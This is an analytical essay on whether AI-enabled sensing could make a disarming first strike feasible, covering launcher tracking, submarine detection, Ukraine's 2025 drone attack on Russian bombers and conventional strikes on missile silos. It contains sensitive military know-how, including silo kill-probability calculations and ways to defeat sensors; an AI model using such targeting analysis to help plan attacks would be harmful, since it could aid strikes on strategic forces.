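Machine-learning software would have to do most of the searching through images from a large satellite constellation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accept that such software could in principle help a state find and track launchers. They add that its contribution is limited because a disarming strike needs the results in real time.

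Software can also report high confidence in wrong answers. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a surface-to-surface missile, using data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. Fetter and Sankaran report that when testers gave it data on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent. Image recognition has improved a great deal since that result in 2021, but a better model would still have few examples of how Russian or Chinese launchers would look in a real war, because their crews may never practise with all their camouflage and decoys in peacetime.

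False alarms add to the problem, as in the earlier example of 100,000 vehicles. Suppose there are 200 launchers and 20,000 similar vehicles, and the software again detects 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. It gives 190 true alerts and 200 false ones, and misses ten launchers. The attacker can fire at all 390, which takes about twice as many weapons as firing only at the 190 real launchers, or have analysts check each alert while the launchers keep moving.

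A second sensor helps, but the attacker must choose between fewer false alerts and fewer missed launchers. Suppose the second sensor has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent. If the attacker fires only when both sensors agree, false alerts fall from 200 to about two, but the attacker misses about 20 launchers. If the attacker fires when either sensor gives an alert, fewer than one launcher escapes on average, but there are about 400 false targets. An ordinary air campaign would wait for both sensors to agree to save weapons, but a splendid first strike would probably have to act on either alert, because Russia's mobile launchers can carry almost three warheads each on average. In practice, the sensors' errors would not be independent, because a launcher in a tunnel is invisible to both and a good decoy can fool both.

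Searching a wider area produces many more false alarms. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a false-alarm rate of only 0.01 per cent could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher, which is consistent with searching a whole country's traffic. An attacker who could rule out most of the country beforehand would face far fewer false targets.

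### Bracken's case for tracking habits

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI, combined with hacked phones, computer vision, drones and sensors in space, now lets militaries reliably track mobile targets such as missile launchers. He says they could not do this until quite recently.

His main example is an American car insurer's phone app. Drivers install it to get a discount, and it records their speed, routes and number of left turns. The insurer combines the data into a "behavioral life pattern", from which it can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. An intelligence service might look for similar patterns in a missile unit's fuel deliveries, escort vehicles, nearby road closures and soldiers' phones, so no single source would have to show the launcher itself.

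Bracken made an earlier version of the argument in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016). Uber sends cars to the parts of a city it expects to be busy, and FedEx moves aircraft to the hubs where it expects demand. A military could likewise send its drones to the areas where it expects launchers and point its satellites there.

Prediction of this kind could cut false alarms sharply. Suppose the software learns that 80 per cent of the launchers are usually in 10 per cent of the area, and the 20,000 similar vehicles are spread evenly. Searching only that tenth reduces the false alerts from 200 to 20 and still finds 152 of the 200 launchers. That would be an excellent result for damage limitation, but a splendid first strike would fail because 48 launchers would survive.

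The insurance comparison also leaves out the hider's incentives. A driver who wants the discount carries a phone that reports its position, but a missile crew can leave its phones behind and its commanders can change the routine. Movements observed in peacetime may also be a poor guide to a crisis, when launchers go to places they have seldom or never used. Bracken accepts that hiders adapt. He writes that each improvement in performance leads to a counter, and in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) he described mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together. His argument is strongest as a warning that launchers are less safe than they were.

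### What the modelling studies found

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming more vulnerable. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argued that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. They modelled how well radar satellites and drones could watch North Korea's roads, and concluded that hiding launchers there had become much harder. But China has roughly 80 times North Korea's area and Russia about 140 times, so the same number of satellites would cover either country much more thinly.

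Lieber and Press are more careful about Russia and China than some of those who cite them. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, says that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge". They expect the most powerful countries to keep survivable forces, while weaker ones with smaller arsenals struggle to do so. The trend they describe could be real even if a splendid first strike against Russia or China remains infeasible.

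When China's first mobile intercontinental missile, the DF-31, was new, the Chinese arms-control scholar Li Bin examined whether it could evade a proposed American space radar by moving and hiding (*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, 2007). He doubted that the radar could track the launchers persistently if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But he did not think the launchers were certain to survive, because the United States had enough nuclear warheads to attack large areas. A conventional attacker could not do this, so it would depend much more on persistent tracking.

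In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang modelled nuclear attacks on China's whole nuclear force by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in these cases. Yet China seems to have been content with this for decades, and Wu concludes that it sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. In an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he explains that the attacker must have enough doubt about destroying everything to be deterred. On this view, China can deter the United States without knowing that its launchers would survive.

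Wu's last case is also 16 years old. China's force has grown greatly since then, so an attacker has many more targets, but sensors have improved too. His results can't show which change matters more.

A more recent thesis by MacDonald (2021), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concentrates on tracking alone. He designed several constellations of radar satellites and ran many randomised simulations of their passes to estimate how often they would detect launchers. He then modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position would grow, and divided the possible area into tiles to estimate how many weapons an attack would need. Tracking would take at least 50 satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost roughly a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald judged that cheap countermeasures, some already available, could defeat such a system, so it was unlikely to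 threaten launchers enough to upset strategic stability.

The United States could probably afford a few hundred billion dollars over a decade or two, and costs are falling. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by the pseudonymous pimpale, argues that the necessary satellites use known technology and are merely too expensive or too slow to build today. If AI speeds up military research and makes large space systems cheap, a first strike could become feasible. This is a reasonable objection to treating MacDonald's price as a permanent barrier, but a weaker objection to his finding about countermeasures, because AI could also speed up the defender's research.

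### The hunts in Iraq and Iran

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers at Israel and Saudi Arabia while the US-led coalition controlled the air. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, which the US Air Force commissioned after the war, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of the objects they hit, if not all, seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers. Aircrews saw 42 launches, which gave away the launchers' positions, but located the launcher well enough to attack only eight times.

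Lieber and Press accept that the coalition had "enormous difficulty" with the Scuds, but argue that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and processes their data much faster. Two recent campaigns against Iran have tested the newer methods.

On the fourth day of its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, Israel's military said it had destroyed more than 120 missile launchers, about a third of Iran's total. Even if this wartime count by the attacker was right, about two-thirds of the launchers were left, and Iran kept firing until the ceasefire.

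The American and Israeli campaign of 2026 was much larger. On 19 March, nearly three weeks into it, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Iran's ballistic missile attacks on US forces had fallen by 90 per cent. A CNN report carried by KQ2 noted that the Pentagon was counting launches rather than destroyed equipment. Launches can fall because launchers have been lost, but also because crews are hiding, rubble has blocked their tunnels, or commanders are saving missiles.

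US intelligence estimates of what survived were much less favourable. Nearly half of Iran's launchers were still intact at the beginning of April, according to CNN reporting relayed in Aaj News' *Iran retains significant missile, drone capabilities despite strikes* (2026). Politis' *Despite Heavy Strikes, Iran Retains Significant Military Capability* adds that this figure may include launchers that strikes had buried but not destroyed.

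A month later the estimates were higher. An American official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Iran still had about 75 per cent of its pre-war mobile launchers and 70 per cent of its missiles. The day before, President Trump had put the surviving missiles at "18, 19 percent". Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites* reports that The New York Times put the surviving launchers at about 70 per cent and said that Iran could again use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

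The share of surviving launchers may have risen because Iran dug some of them out. The official cited by the Inquirer said Iran had reopened almost all its underground storage sites, repaired some damaged missiles and finished others that were nearly complete when the war began. Different counting methods could also explain part of the rise. Trapping a launcher underground helps a disarming strike only if the attacker can keep it trapped, or can destroy it before the defender clears the entrance.

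The uncertainty lasted well beyond the main campaign. In November, US intelligence put Iran's stock at between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). Officials had low confidence in the estimate because the missiles were hard to track. Ben Ari (2026) notes in the Israeli news site ynet that this is at least half the pre-war stock. Some of the missiles may be new, since The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes* cites Western assessments that Iran kept important factories and can replenish its arsenal. But after months of surveillance and bombing, the estimate still had a range of 1,000 missiles, which is too imprecise for a splendid first strike.

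Iran's launchers were easier to destroy than Russia's or China's would be in some ways and harder in others. American aircraft could fly over Iran for weeks with its air defences badly damaged, which they could not do over Russia or China at the start of a war. But Iran had spent decades preparing tunnels for such a campaign, and many of its missiles are smaller and easier to hide than intercontinental ones. A surprise attack on Russia might also catch more launchers in their garrisons. Even so, the results in Iran fell far short of what a disarming strike would need. If 75 per cent of Russia's 198 launchers survived, about 149 would be left. If the attacker cut the survival rate to a tenth of that, or 7.5 per cent, Russia would still have about 15 launchers, with up to 42 warheads.

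### How launchers hide, and whether better sensors can beat them

The simplest way to hide a mobile launcher is to make it look like an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launch vehicle looked like a common semi-trailer truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran think that even with the best satellite images, analysts could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of real trucks on Soviet roads. The National Interest's *North Korea's New ICBMs* cites reports that Pakistan moves nuclear weapons along normal roads in civilian vehicles. Russia's and China's current intercontinental launchers are far larger than ordinary trucks, so either country would need new missiles and vehicles to copy the Soviet idea. Bracken's methods might still expose such a truck if guards and support vehicles always travelled with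 it.

Decoys, by contrast, make worthless objects look valuable, and better sensors do weaken them. Suppose a defender sets out ten decoys for each of 200 launchers. If the attacker has four sensors, and each independently exposes half the decoys, only 125 of the 2,000 remain convincing. To keep more of them convincing, the defender has to build decoys that also move, give off heat and produce the right radar echoes, which costs more.

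Radio decoys are cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could produce many false transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, with hundreds of decoy transmitters for each authentic one. Launcher crews can communicate by landline, laser or very short radio bursts. A defender can also jam radar satellites, though heavy jamming over one region may lead the attacker to search there.

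Most sensors, including cameras and radar satellites, cannot detect a launcher deep in a tunnel. Chinese state media reported in 2018 that the country's military had built 5,000 kilometres of tunnels, according to ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*. An attacker can still watch and bomb the entrances. The campaign against Iran suggests that such attacks can keep launchers out of action for a time, but that a determined defender can recover many of them.

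More satellites also make it riskier for mobile launchers to leave hiding. Arms Control Wonk's *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem* distinguishes the area a satellite is viewing from the wider area it could turn to view. A launcher crew can work out when a satellite will pass but may not know exactly where it is pointing, so the crew has to treat every pass as a possible sighting. If passes are an hour apart, the crew can move between them. Near-continuous coverage would remove those gaps and force the crew to choose between moving in view and staying in a place the attacker may already know.

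The hider can also attack the recognition software. Researchers have found that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a program misclassify it. A pattern designed to fool one program often fools others, so the hider may not need to know how the attacker's software works. In 2020 one team broke 13 proposed defences against such attacks. Horowitz and his co-authors add that an enemy could tamper with the data used to train the software. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tests on older programs, and a pattern that works on a screen may fail on a muddy launcher seen by radar. Fetter and Sankaran report that nobody has found a defence or an attack that always works.

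Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI helps deception as well as detection, and so need not make nuclear forces easier to find. A defender could use AI to predict what an attacker's sensors will detect and what its analysts will conclude, then plan movements, decoys and signals to mislead them. Adding sensors doesn't automatically solve this problem for the attacker, because the defender can feed false evidence to each one. But that evidence has to be consistent across all the sensors, which gets harder as the attacker adds more kinds.

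Neither side can test its methods fully before a war, but the uncertainty hurts the attacker more. If the defender's tricks fail for 90 per cent of its launchers, the other 10 per cent survive and the splendid first strike has still failed. The attacker would also have only minutes to fix any problem it discovered during the strike. In 1991 Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris interfered with the American Patriot missile defence system, which needed 11 software changes before it worked against them.

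The attacker's best opportunity comes before the launchers leave their bases, while their positions are known. Fetter and Sankaran point out that satellites can be dangerous even if they don't follow launchers continuously. If satellites show crews preparing to disperse, an attacker who already expects war may decide to strike within a few hours.

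## Finding missile submarines and catching bombers on the ground

A missile submarine on patrol is much harder to find than a launcher on a road, because seawater blocks light, radar and most radio waves within a short distance. Sound travels much farther underwater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Bombers on the ground are easy to find, so the attacker's main problem is reaching them before they take off.

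### How far sonar reaches

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It sends out no signal, so an attack submarine, which hunts other vessels, can use it without revealing itself. The sonar's range depends on how loud the target is compared with the surrounding sea. In the simplest case, sound spreads equally in all directions and its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a tenfold increase in sea noise cuts the range to about a third.

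Real seas vary at least that much. Stefanick (2025) reports in *Undersea nuclear forces* that background noise in the deep South China Sea can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, and that shipping has been raising it about tenfold per decade in the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia. How sound travels also depends on temperature, depth and the type of seabed. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) concludes that warming seas will affect how well submarines can hide.

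Stefanick cites Chinese researchers who estimated the range at which American sensors could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, which runs between Japanese islands from the East China Sea to the Pacific. The table combines their results for two ways of processing the sound.

| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

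The strait is about 250 kilometres wide. If each seabed array could detect a slow submarine 63 kilometres away, two arrays would cover it. If the detection range were five kilometres, it would take 25 arrays.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine, and can then avoid the sonar. This matters less to a navy guarding its own waters, which doesn't need to hide. It can place a few loud transmitters among many silent receivers, and an intruder will know where the transmitters are but not the receivers.

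### Magnetism, wakes and lasers

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can detect the distortion from about a kilometre away. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range takes a sensor eight times as sensitive. Some developers claim that quantum magnetometers could reach six kilometres, which would take about 216 times the sensitivity. Stefanick warns that decoys could easily fool such a sensor. 19FortyFive's *China's Quantum and Kelvin Wake Sensors Could Change Submarine Warfare* reports Chinese claims of a quantum sensor carried by a drone, but calls the technology emerging, not proven. Even a range of six kilometres would be far more useful in a narrow strait than in an ocean.

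A moving submarine also leaves turbulence and underwater waves that can spread to the surface, where a radar satellite may detect them. In Chinese simulations, the chance of detection fell sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, or the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are slow and deep, but an attack submarine chasing one through shallow water may have to go faster and nearer the surface. This method could therefore help the side protecting its missile submarines more than the side hunting them.

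Lidar measures the reflections of laser pulses. According to CSIS's *Non-acoustic submarine detection*, it can currently reach a depth of 200 metres, which some expect to increase to 500. Clouds, which cover 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, block it. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at seven kilometres a second would need to send about 2,000 pulses a second for three to hit a hull ten metres wide, and any other object of that size would produce a false contact.

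### Underwater drones

Underwater drones could carry sensors much closer to a submarine, and Horowitz and colleagues suggested in 2019 that autonomous ones might shadow nuclear-armed submarines. Their limited endurance is a serious obstacle. In a Chinese study of an improved power system, a large drone had a calculated range of 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour. That is about 12 days of travel, whereas a nuclear-powered submarine can stay at sea for months.

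Drones could work in relays, but each would have to hand over to another wherever the submarine was. If they could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, as Stefanick assumes, covering a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones on station, plus more in transit or under repair. With a range of 100 kilometres, about 1,000 would be enough, but a transmitter that loud would be even more likely to alert the submarine.

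The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* is less reassuring. It argues that Americans should assume drones will eventually be able to track their missile submarines, because submarines have trouble hearing small, slow vehicles and would reveal themselves by using active sonar. This is a good reason to expect drones near ports and straits, but it doesn't show how they could follow a submarine for weeks across an ocean.

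### Machine learning and the "transparent ocean"

Machine learning can pick out faint patterns in sonar recordings, such as the steady tone of a pump. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies that analysts most often expect to expose submarines and found that only machine learning could improve detection, though he calls the advances "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". In an earlier summary of the work, he explained that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors don't address what currently limits detection, and that space-based sensors and lidar would need implausibly large advances.

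Software can make better use of the sound that reaches an underwater microphone, but it can't change how loud the submarine or the sea is. Published detection programs still perform worse as the submarine's sound gets fainter relative to the background noise. Longer arrays of microphones and longer recordings help, but only up to a point, because the sea scrambles sound over time and distance.

False alarms are a problem at sea as well as on land. A search of a large area can involve a million detection decisions an hour, and tracking software can link false contacts into paths that look as real as a submarine's. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, the software can lose real targets even with unlimited computing power. A defender can add more false contacts with a decoy that plays a recording of a submarine.

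Roger Bradbury of the Australian National University (ANU) led the best-known pessimistic forecast, *Transparent Oceans?* (2020). According to a summary by the ANU School of Cybernetics, *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), missile submarines' advantages are "likely to evaporate" over about 30 years as detection outpaces countermeasures. Pimpale thinks AI-assisted research could make submarine-finding systems practical in the mid-2030s. Stefanick expects submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 years, so he and Bradbury disagree partly about what happens after the 2040s.

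Recent Chinese work partly supports the pessimists. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a five-layer sensor network from the seabed to space across the western Pacific. In an August 2025 exercise, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time. But a network near China mainly threatens American attack submarines, and so helps protect China's own missile submarines. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China could build extensive seabed sensors close to home, though he considers the undersea domain America's largest military advantage over China.

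Another Chinese study reportedly claims that an AI system can detect 95 per cent of submarines, and DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) asks whether this is a bluff. If the figure held in a real ocean and each detection were independent, the chance of finding every submarine in a fleet of ten would still be only about 60 per cent.

### Finding a submarine once and following it until the attack

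For a splendid first strike, the attacker has to know the positions of all armed submarines at sea at the same moment, whereas in an ordinary naval war, finding a submarine once may be enough to sink it.

Stefanick works through a search that could apply to either Russian or Chinese home waters. Five missile submarines patrol separate regions of 600,000 square kilometres each, and the United States knows the boundaries. Two American attack submarines search each region at 10 kilometres an hour. They detect any target within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms and meet no opposition. Each pair covers 400 square kilometres an hour, or the whole region in about 63 days. But the target can move into water that the searchers have already covered, so the chance of having found it after t days is roughly:

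1 − e^(−t/63)

The chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180. By the same formula, reaching a 99 per cent chance would take about 13 months. Searching Russian and Chinese waters at once would occupy 20 attack submarines, and the US Navy had 50 in 2022.

The searchers would also have to keep following each submarine they found. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so the follower has to keep changing position to work out where the target is. It therefore needs to be quieter than the target and at least as fast. If each follower had a 1 per cent chance per day of losing contact for good, the probability of still following after 60 days would be about 55 per cent for one submarine and 5 per cent for all five.

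The US Navy came close to tracking all of the Soviet Union's missile submarines in the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of its Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Navy knew where they were and had an attack submarine behind those at sea. US submarines were then much quieter than Soviet ones, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage. If Russia and China can hide their submarines better than the Soviet Union did, the Navy's success against a noisy Soviet fleet doesn't show that it could trail theirs.

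The best place to start looking for a missile submarine is outside the enemy's port, where the attacker doesn't have to search an ocean. But the defender can concentrate its sensors there. A missile submarine can also lead a follower past hidden sensors, a tactic called delousing. If, at any moment, those sensors are twice as likely to detect the intruder as the intruder is to find its target, the defender will detect the intruder first two times out of three.

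### The American, Russian and Chinese fleets

American missile submarines are probably the quietest in the world, and they patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Searching an area ten times the size of the one in Stefanick's example would take the same number of boats ten times as long. He considers the American submarines at sea "essentially invulnerable" today. They need the most protection in port and on the way to deep water.

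Russia's newer submarines are nearly as quiet as American ones. An American general said in 2021 that Russia's newest cruise-missile submarines were almost on a par with their American counterparts, and US naval intelligence had judged Russia's Borei missile submarines only marginally noisier than those Russian cruise-missile boats. Eight of Russia's 13 missile submarines are Boreis. The latest, the Knyaz Pozharsky, joined the fleet in 2025, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says was a year late.

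Russia keeps its missile submarines mainly in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, where aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors can help protect them. A Russian design bureau is offering an underwater drone that imitates a submarine and can travel 1,400 kilometres. Finland's entry into NATO has made the northern bases less secure by putting them within 200 kilometres of the alliance's territory. But Russia has about 928 warheads, some of them in storage, for its 13 missile submarines, so a single missed submarine could carry about 71, the average per boat.

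China has at least six missile submarines, all of the Type 094, and TWZ's *China's Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missile Test In The Pacific Is A Big Deal* (2026) cites reports of two more under construction. Army Recognition's *US officially recognizes the Type 094 Jin-class submarine* describes the original design as significantly louder than recent American or Russian boats, though China has improved later ones. Even the louder boats can still be hard to find. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding China's missile submarines once a crisis began, and he wanted the navy to follow each one from the start of its patrol.

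China's next type, the 096, is still in development but could be much quieter. An early Chinese source put the noise of the 094 at 120 decibels, while Army Recognition's *China develops Type 096 ballistic missile submarine* reports Chinese claims of 95 to 100 for the 096. If the figures are accurate and comparable, the 096 would give off a hundredth of the 094's sound power or less, and under the simple rule above, its detection range would be a tenth of the 094's or less.

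To reach the open Pacific, Chinese submarines have to pass through straits full of foreign sensors, such as the Miyako and Luzon straits. Chinascope reports that their patrols remain largely in the South China Sea. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, July 10, 2026* (2026) describes China's undersea force as particularly vulnerable to interdiction. Longer-range missiles would reduce the submarines' need to leave the South China Sea.

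On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2, which can reach Alaska and Hawaii, but not the continental United States, from waters near China. RUSI's *The Maritime Leg of China's Naval Deterrent is Coming of Age* says it is widely assumed to have been the newer JL-3, which has a range of about 10,000 kilometres. Whichever missile China tested, the Pentagon estimates that the JL-3 has already replaced every deployed JL-2.

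Seattle is about 8,600 kilometres from the Bohai Gulf in northern China and 11,000 from Hainan, the southern island where China bases most of these submarines. A JL-3 could therefore reach the north-western United States from the gulf but not from Hainan, and the submarine would not have to pass through a monitored strait before launching it. But the gulf is very shallow, so a submarine there would have little depth to hide in. China may be keeping open the option of using the gulf. Defence24 reports that one Type 094 has appeared periodically at a northern base since May 2025, after almost a decade in which observers saw none there.

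Very few missile submarines may be at sea in peacetime. The Pentagon calls China's patrols "near-continuous", but satellite images of 8 March 2026 showed all six of its missile submarines in port. This supports pimpale's argument, at least for China, that an attacker would have only a handful of submarines to locate in a surprise peacetime attack. Within days of a warning, the attacker could face several. A single missed submarine could carry 12 missiles, although outsiders aren't certain that China arms them with nuclear warheads on patrol. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists thinks China might, based partly on private suggestions from US officials.

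### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bombers with small drones smuggled into the country. The attack took 18 months to plan. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), trucks carried 117 drones towards the bases in wooden containers with remote-controlled roofs. The pilots probably controlled the drones through mobile phone networks, perhaps from Ukraine. The SBU meant to hit five bases, but the explosives intended for one of them, Ukrainka, blew up on the way.

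AI was a backup for when the radio link failed, which made jamming less effective as a defence. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route to a designated target. People had already chosen the targets, and President Zelensky emphasised the role of individual pilots.

Sources disagree much more about how many aircraft were damaged than about how many were destroyed. The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft. Ukrainian officials later put the number destroyed at 12 (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Janes also counted 12 destroyed, plus two damaged and eight possibly damaged, for a total of at most 22. The Insider cites a Ukrainian open-source group that counted 22 or 23 hits. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) reports that US officials believed about ten aircraft were destroyed.

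The 12 aircraft in Janes's count are seven Tu-95MS long-range bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. The Federation of American Scientists had estimated, with significant uncertainty, that Russia had 52 Tu-95MS bombers in service, so Ukraine destroyed roughly one in eight of them. Liang found no evidence that Ukraine destroyed any Tu-160s, Russia's other long-range bomber.

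Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases did extensive damage with about a hundred cheap drones. It showed that a conventional attacker can destroy nuclear-capable aircraft without long-range missiles or control of the air. But all the confirmed losses were at two of the five targeted bases, and most of Russia's bombers survived. A disarming strike would have to succeed at every base on the same day, and the discovery of a single truck carrying drones beforehand could alert the whole nuclear force.

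American bombers may be exposed in the same way. The day after the attack, General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said the United States might well ask what it would do against an enemy using Ukraine's methods. In a crisis, either country could disperse its bombers or put some in the air, leaving fewer targets for drones waiting outside the usual bases.

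## Destroying missile silos with conventional weapons

A missile silo can't move, so an attacker can learn its position years in advance, but destroying the missile inside is hard. A strong silo can protect its missile from a one-megaton nuclear explosion half a kilometre away, and conventional explosives long seemed far too weak to destroy it. Arms Control Wonk's *Can CTM Bust Russian Silos?* (2009) quotes the analyst Dennis Gormley, who called the warhead of a Tomahawk, the US Navy's long-range cruise missile, "a mere pinprick" against a hardened silo. Gormley thought that even a submarine-launched Trident missile with a conventional penetrating warhead would have almost no chance. He cited a calculation that the warhead would have to come down within two degrees of the vertical and hit within 13 centimetres of the centre of the silo's domed lid.

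Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He calculated that one Tomahawk, if it reached its target and worked, would almost certainly destroy a missile in a Russian or Chinese silo. Gormley's calculation for the Trident was about penetrating the silo's lid, while Snyder considered a warhead that explodes in the ground beside the silo and destroys the missile by shaking it.

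### How a silo protects its missile

A silo is a vertical tube of concrete and steel, sunk into the ground and closed by an armoured lid. American silos are about 27 metres deep and 3.7 metres across, and the silos for Russia's largest missiles are about 6 metres across. Engineers leave a gap, called rattlespace, between the missile and the wall, and fit springs, dampers or similar devices to absorb shock.

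When a nuclear weapon explodes near a missile silo, its blast wave presses down on the ground as it passes. The ground lurches and carries the silo with it, but the missile lags behind, and the silo wall or the equipment inside strikes it from the side. A hard enough blow wrecks the missile while the concrete around it stays intact.

The ground moves more vertically than horizontally, but the horizontal motion does the damage. According to testimony to the US Congress in 1984, American silos were only as strong as their protection against sideways shock. Snyder found that Chinese rocket engineers modelling a missile's suspension in a silo also concluded that they could neglect the vertical motion.

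Analysts express a silo's hardness as the highest blast pressure it can survive, in pounds per square inch (psi). The US Air Force gave a limit of 2,000 psi for its current silos. According to Soviet records from 1985, the hardest Soviet silos could survive 1,500 psi, about 100 times normal air pressure. There is no reliable public figure for China, and Snyder assumes that its silos are no harder than Russia's. These figures stand for the ground motion that comes with a nuclear blast of that pressure. A pressure of 2,000 psi would not itself crush a silo, since ordinary concrete for heavy loads withstands 4,000 to 5,000 psi.

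### Why the nuclear formula fails for conventional explosives

For nuclear weapons, analysts usually calculate a lethal radius, the distance from the explosion within which the blast pressure exceeds the silo's hardness. For a one-megaton weapon and a 1,500-psi silo, the standard formula gives about 408 metres.

Snyder puts the Tomahawk's charge at the equivalent of 680 kilograms of TNT, for which the same formula gives about 3.6 metres. This result is unreliable because damage also depends on how long the pressure lasts. A silo that fails at 1,000 psi in a one-megaton explosion might survive the same pressure from a 500-kiloton one, whose blast passes sooner. By the usual scaling rule, the blast from the Tomahawk's charge would last about a hundredth as long as the one-megaton blast, so it would give the ground a much smaller push. Measurements of blast pressure so close to a conventional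 explosion are also very uncertain.

A charge that explodes underground pushes directly on the soil, so Snyder compared the ground motion from a buried conventional warhead with that from a nuclear explosion just strong enough to destroy the missile. He used formulas based on a 1957 test in Nevada for the nuclear explosion, and formulas that two US Army researchers had fitted to more than 50 tests for the conventional one.

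The details of the missile's suspension are not public, so Snyder modelled it as a simple spring. The spring's initial compression depends on the ground's peak acceleration multiplied by its peak displacement. A conventional explosion moves the ground more abruptly than a nuclear one but over a shorter distance, so the two can compress the spring equally. Snyder averaged the effect over the depth of the silo and looked for the distance at which the conventional and nuclear averages matched.

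A Tomahawk warhead that explodes 7 metres underground can destroy a 1,500-psi silo from up to 5.9 metres outside its outer wall. Adding the silo's own 3-metre radius gives a lethal radius of 8.93 metres, measured from the silo's centre. There is little room for error beyond that, because in the Army formulas the ground's peak speed falls by more than four-fifths each time the distance doubles.

### The chance that one missile destroys a silo

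A weapon's accuracy is usually given as its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the weapons land. The single-shot kill probability, the chance that one weapon that arrives and works destroys its target, depends on the CEP and the lethal radius (LR):

single-shot kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

The probability is 50 per cent if the lethal radius equals the CEP and about 94 per cent if it is twice the CEP. For the Tomahawk, Snyder used a lethal radius of 8.93 metres and a CEP of 3 metres. The ratio is 2.98 and its square is 8.86, which gives a probability of 99.8 per cent.

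The table compares the Tomahawk with the JASSM, a smaller air-launched cruise missile, and with three American nuclear weapons. All the figures are from Snyder.

| Weapon | CEP | Against a 1,500-psi silo (Russia, China) | Against a 2,000-psi silo (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | 3 m | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| JASSM | 3 m | 0.921 | 0.741 |
| Minuteman III, 300 kilotons | 120 m | 0.96 | 0.92 |
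| Trident, 90 kilotons | 90 m | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Trident, 455 kilotons | 90 m | 1.00 | 0.99 |

On these numbers, a Tomahawk is more likely than a 90-kiloton Trident warhead to destroy a silo-based missile. The Trident warhead, probably the most common in American war plans, has a far larger lethal radius but is much less accurate.

The journal corrected errors in Snyder's article after publication, but at least one remains. The corrected version gives the JASSM's lethal radius as 18.84 feet, or 5.61 metres, but 18.84 feet is 5.74 metres. The kill probability of 0.921 matches 5.74 metres, so only the printed conversion seems to be wrong.

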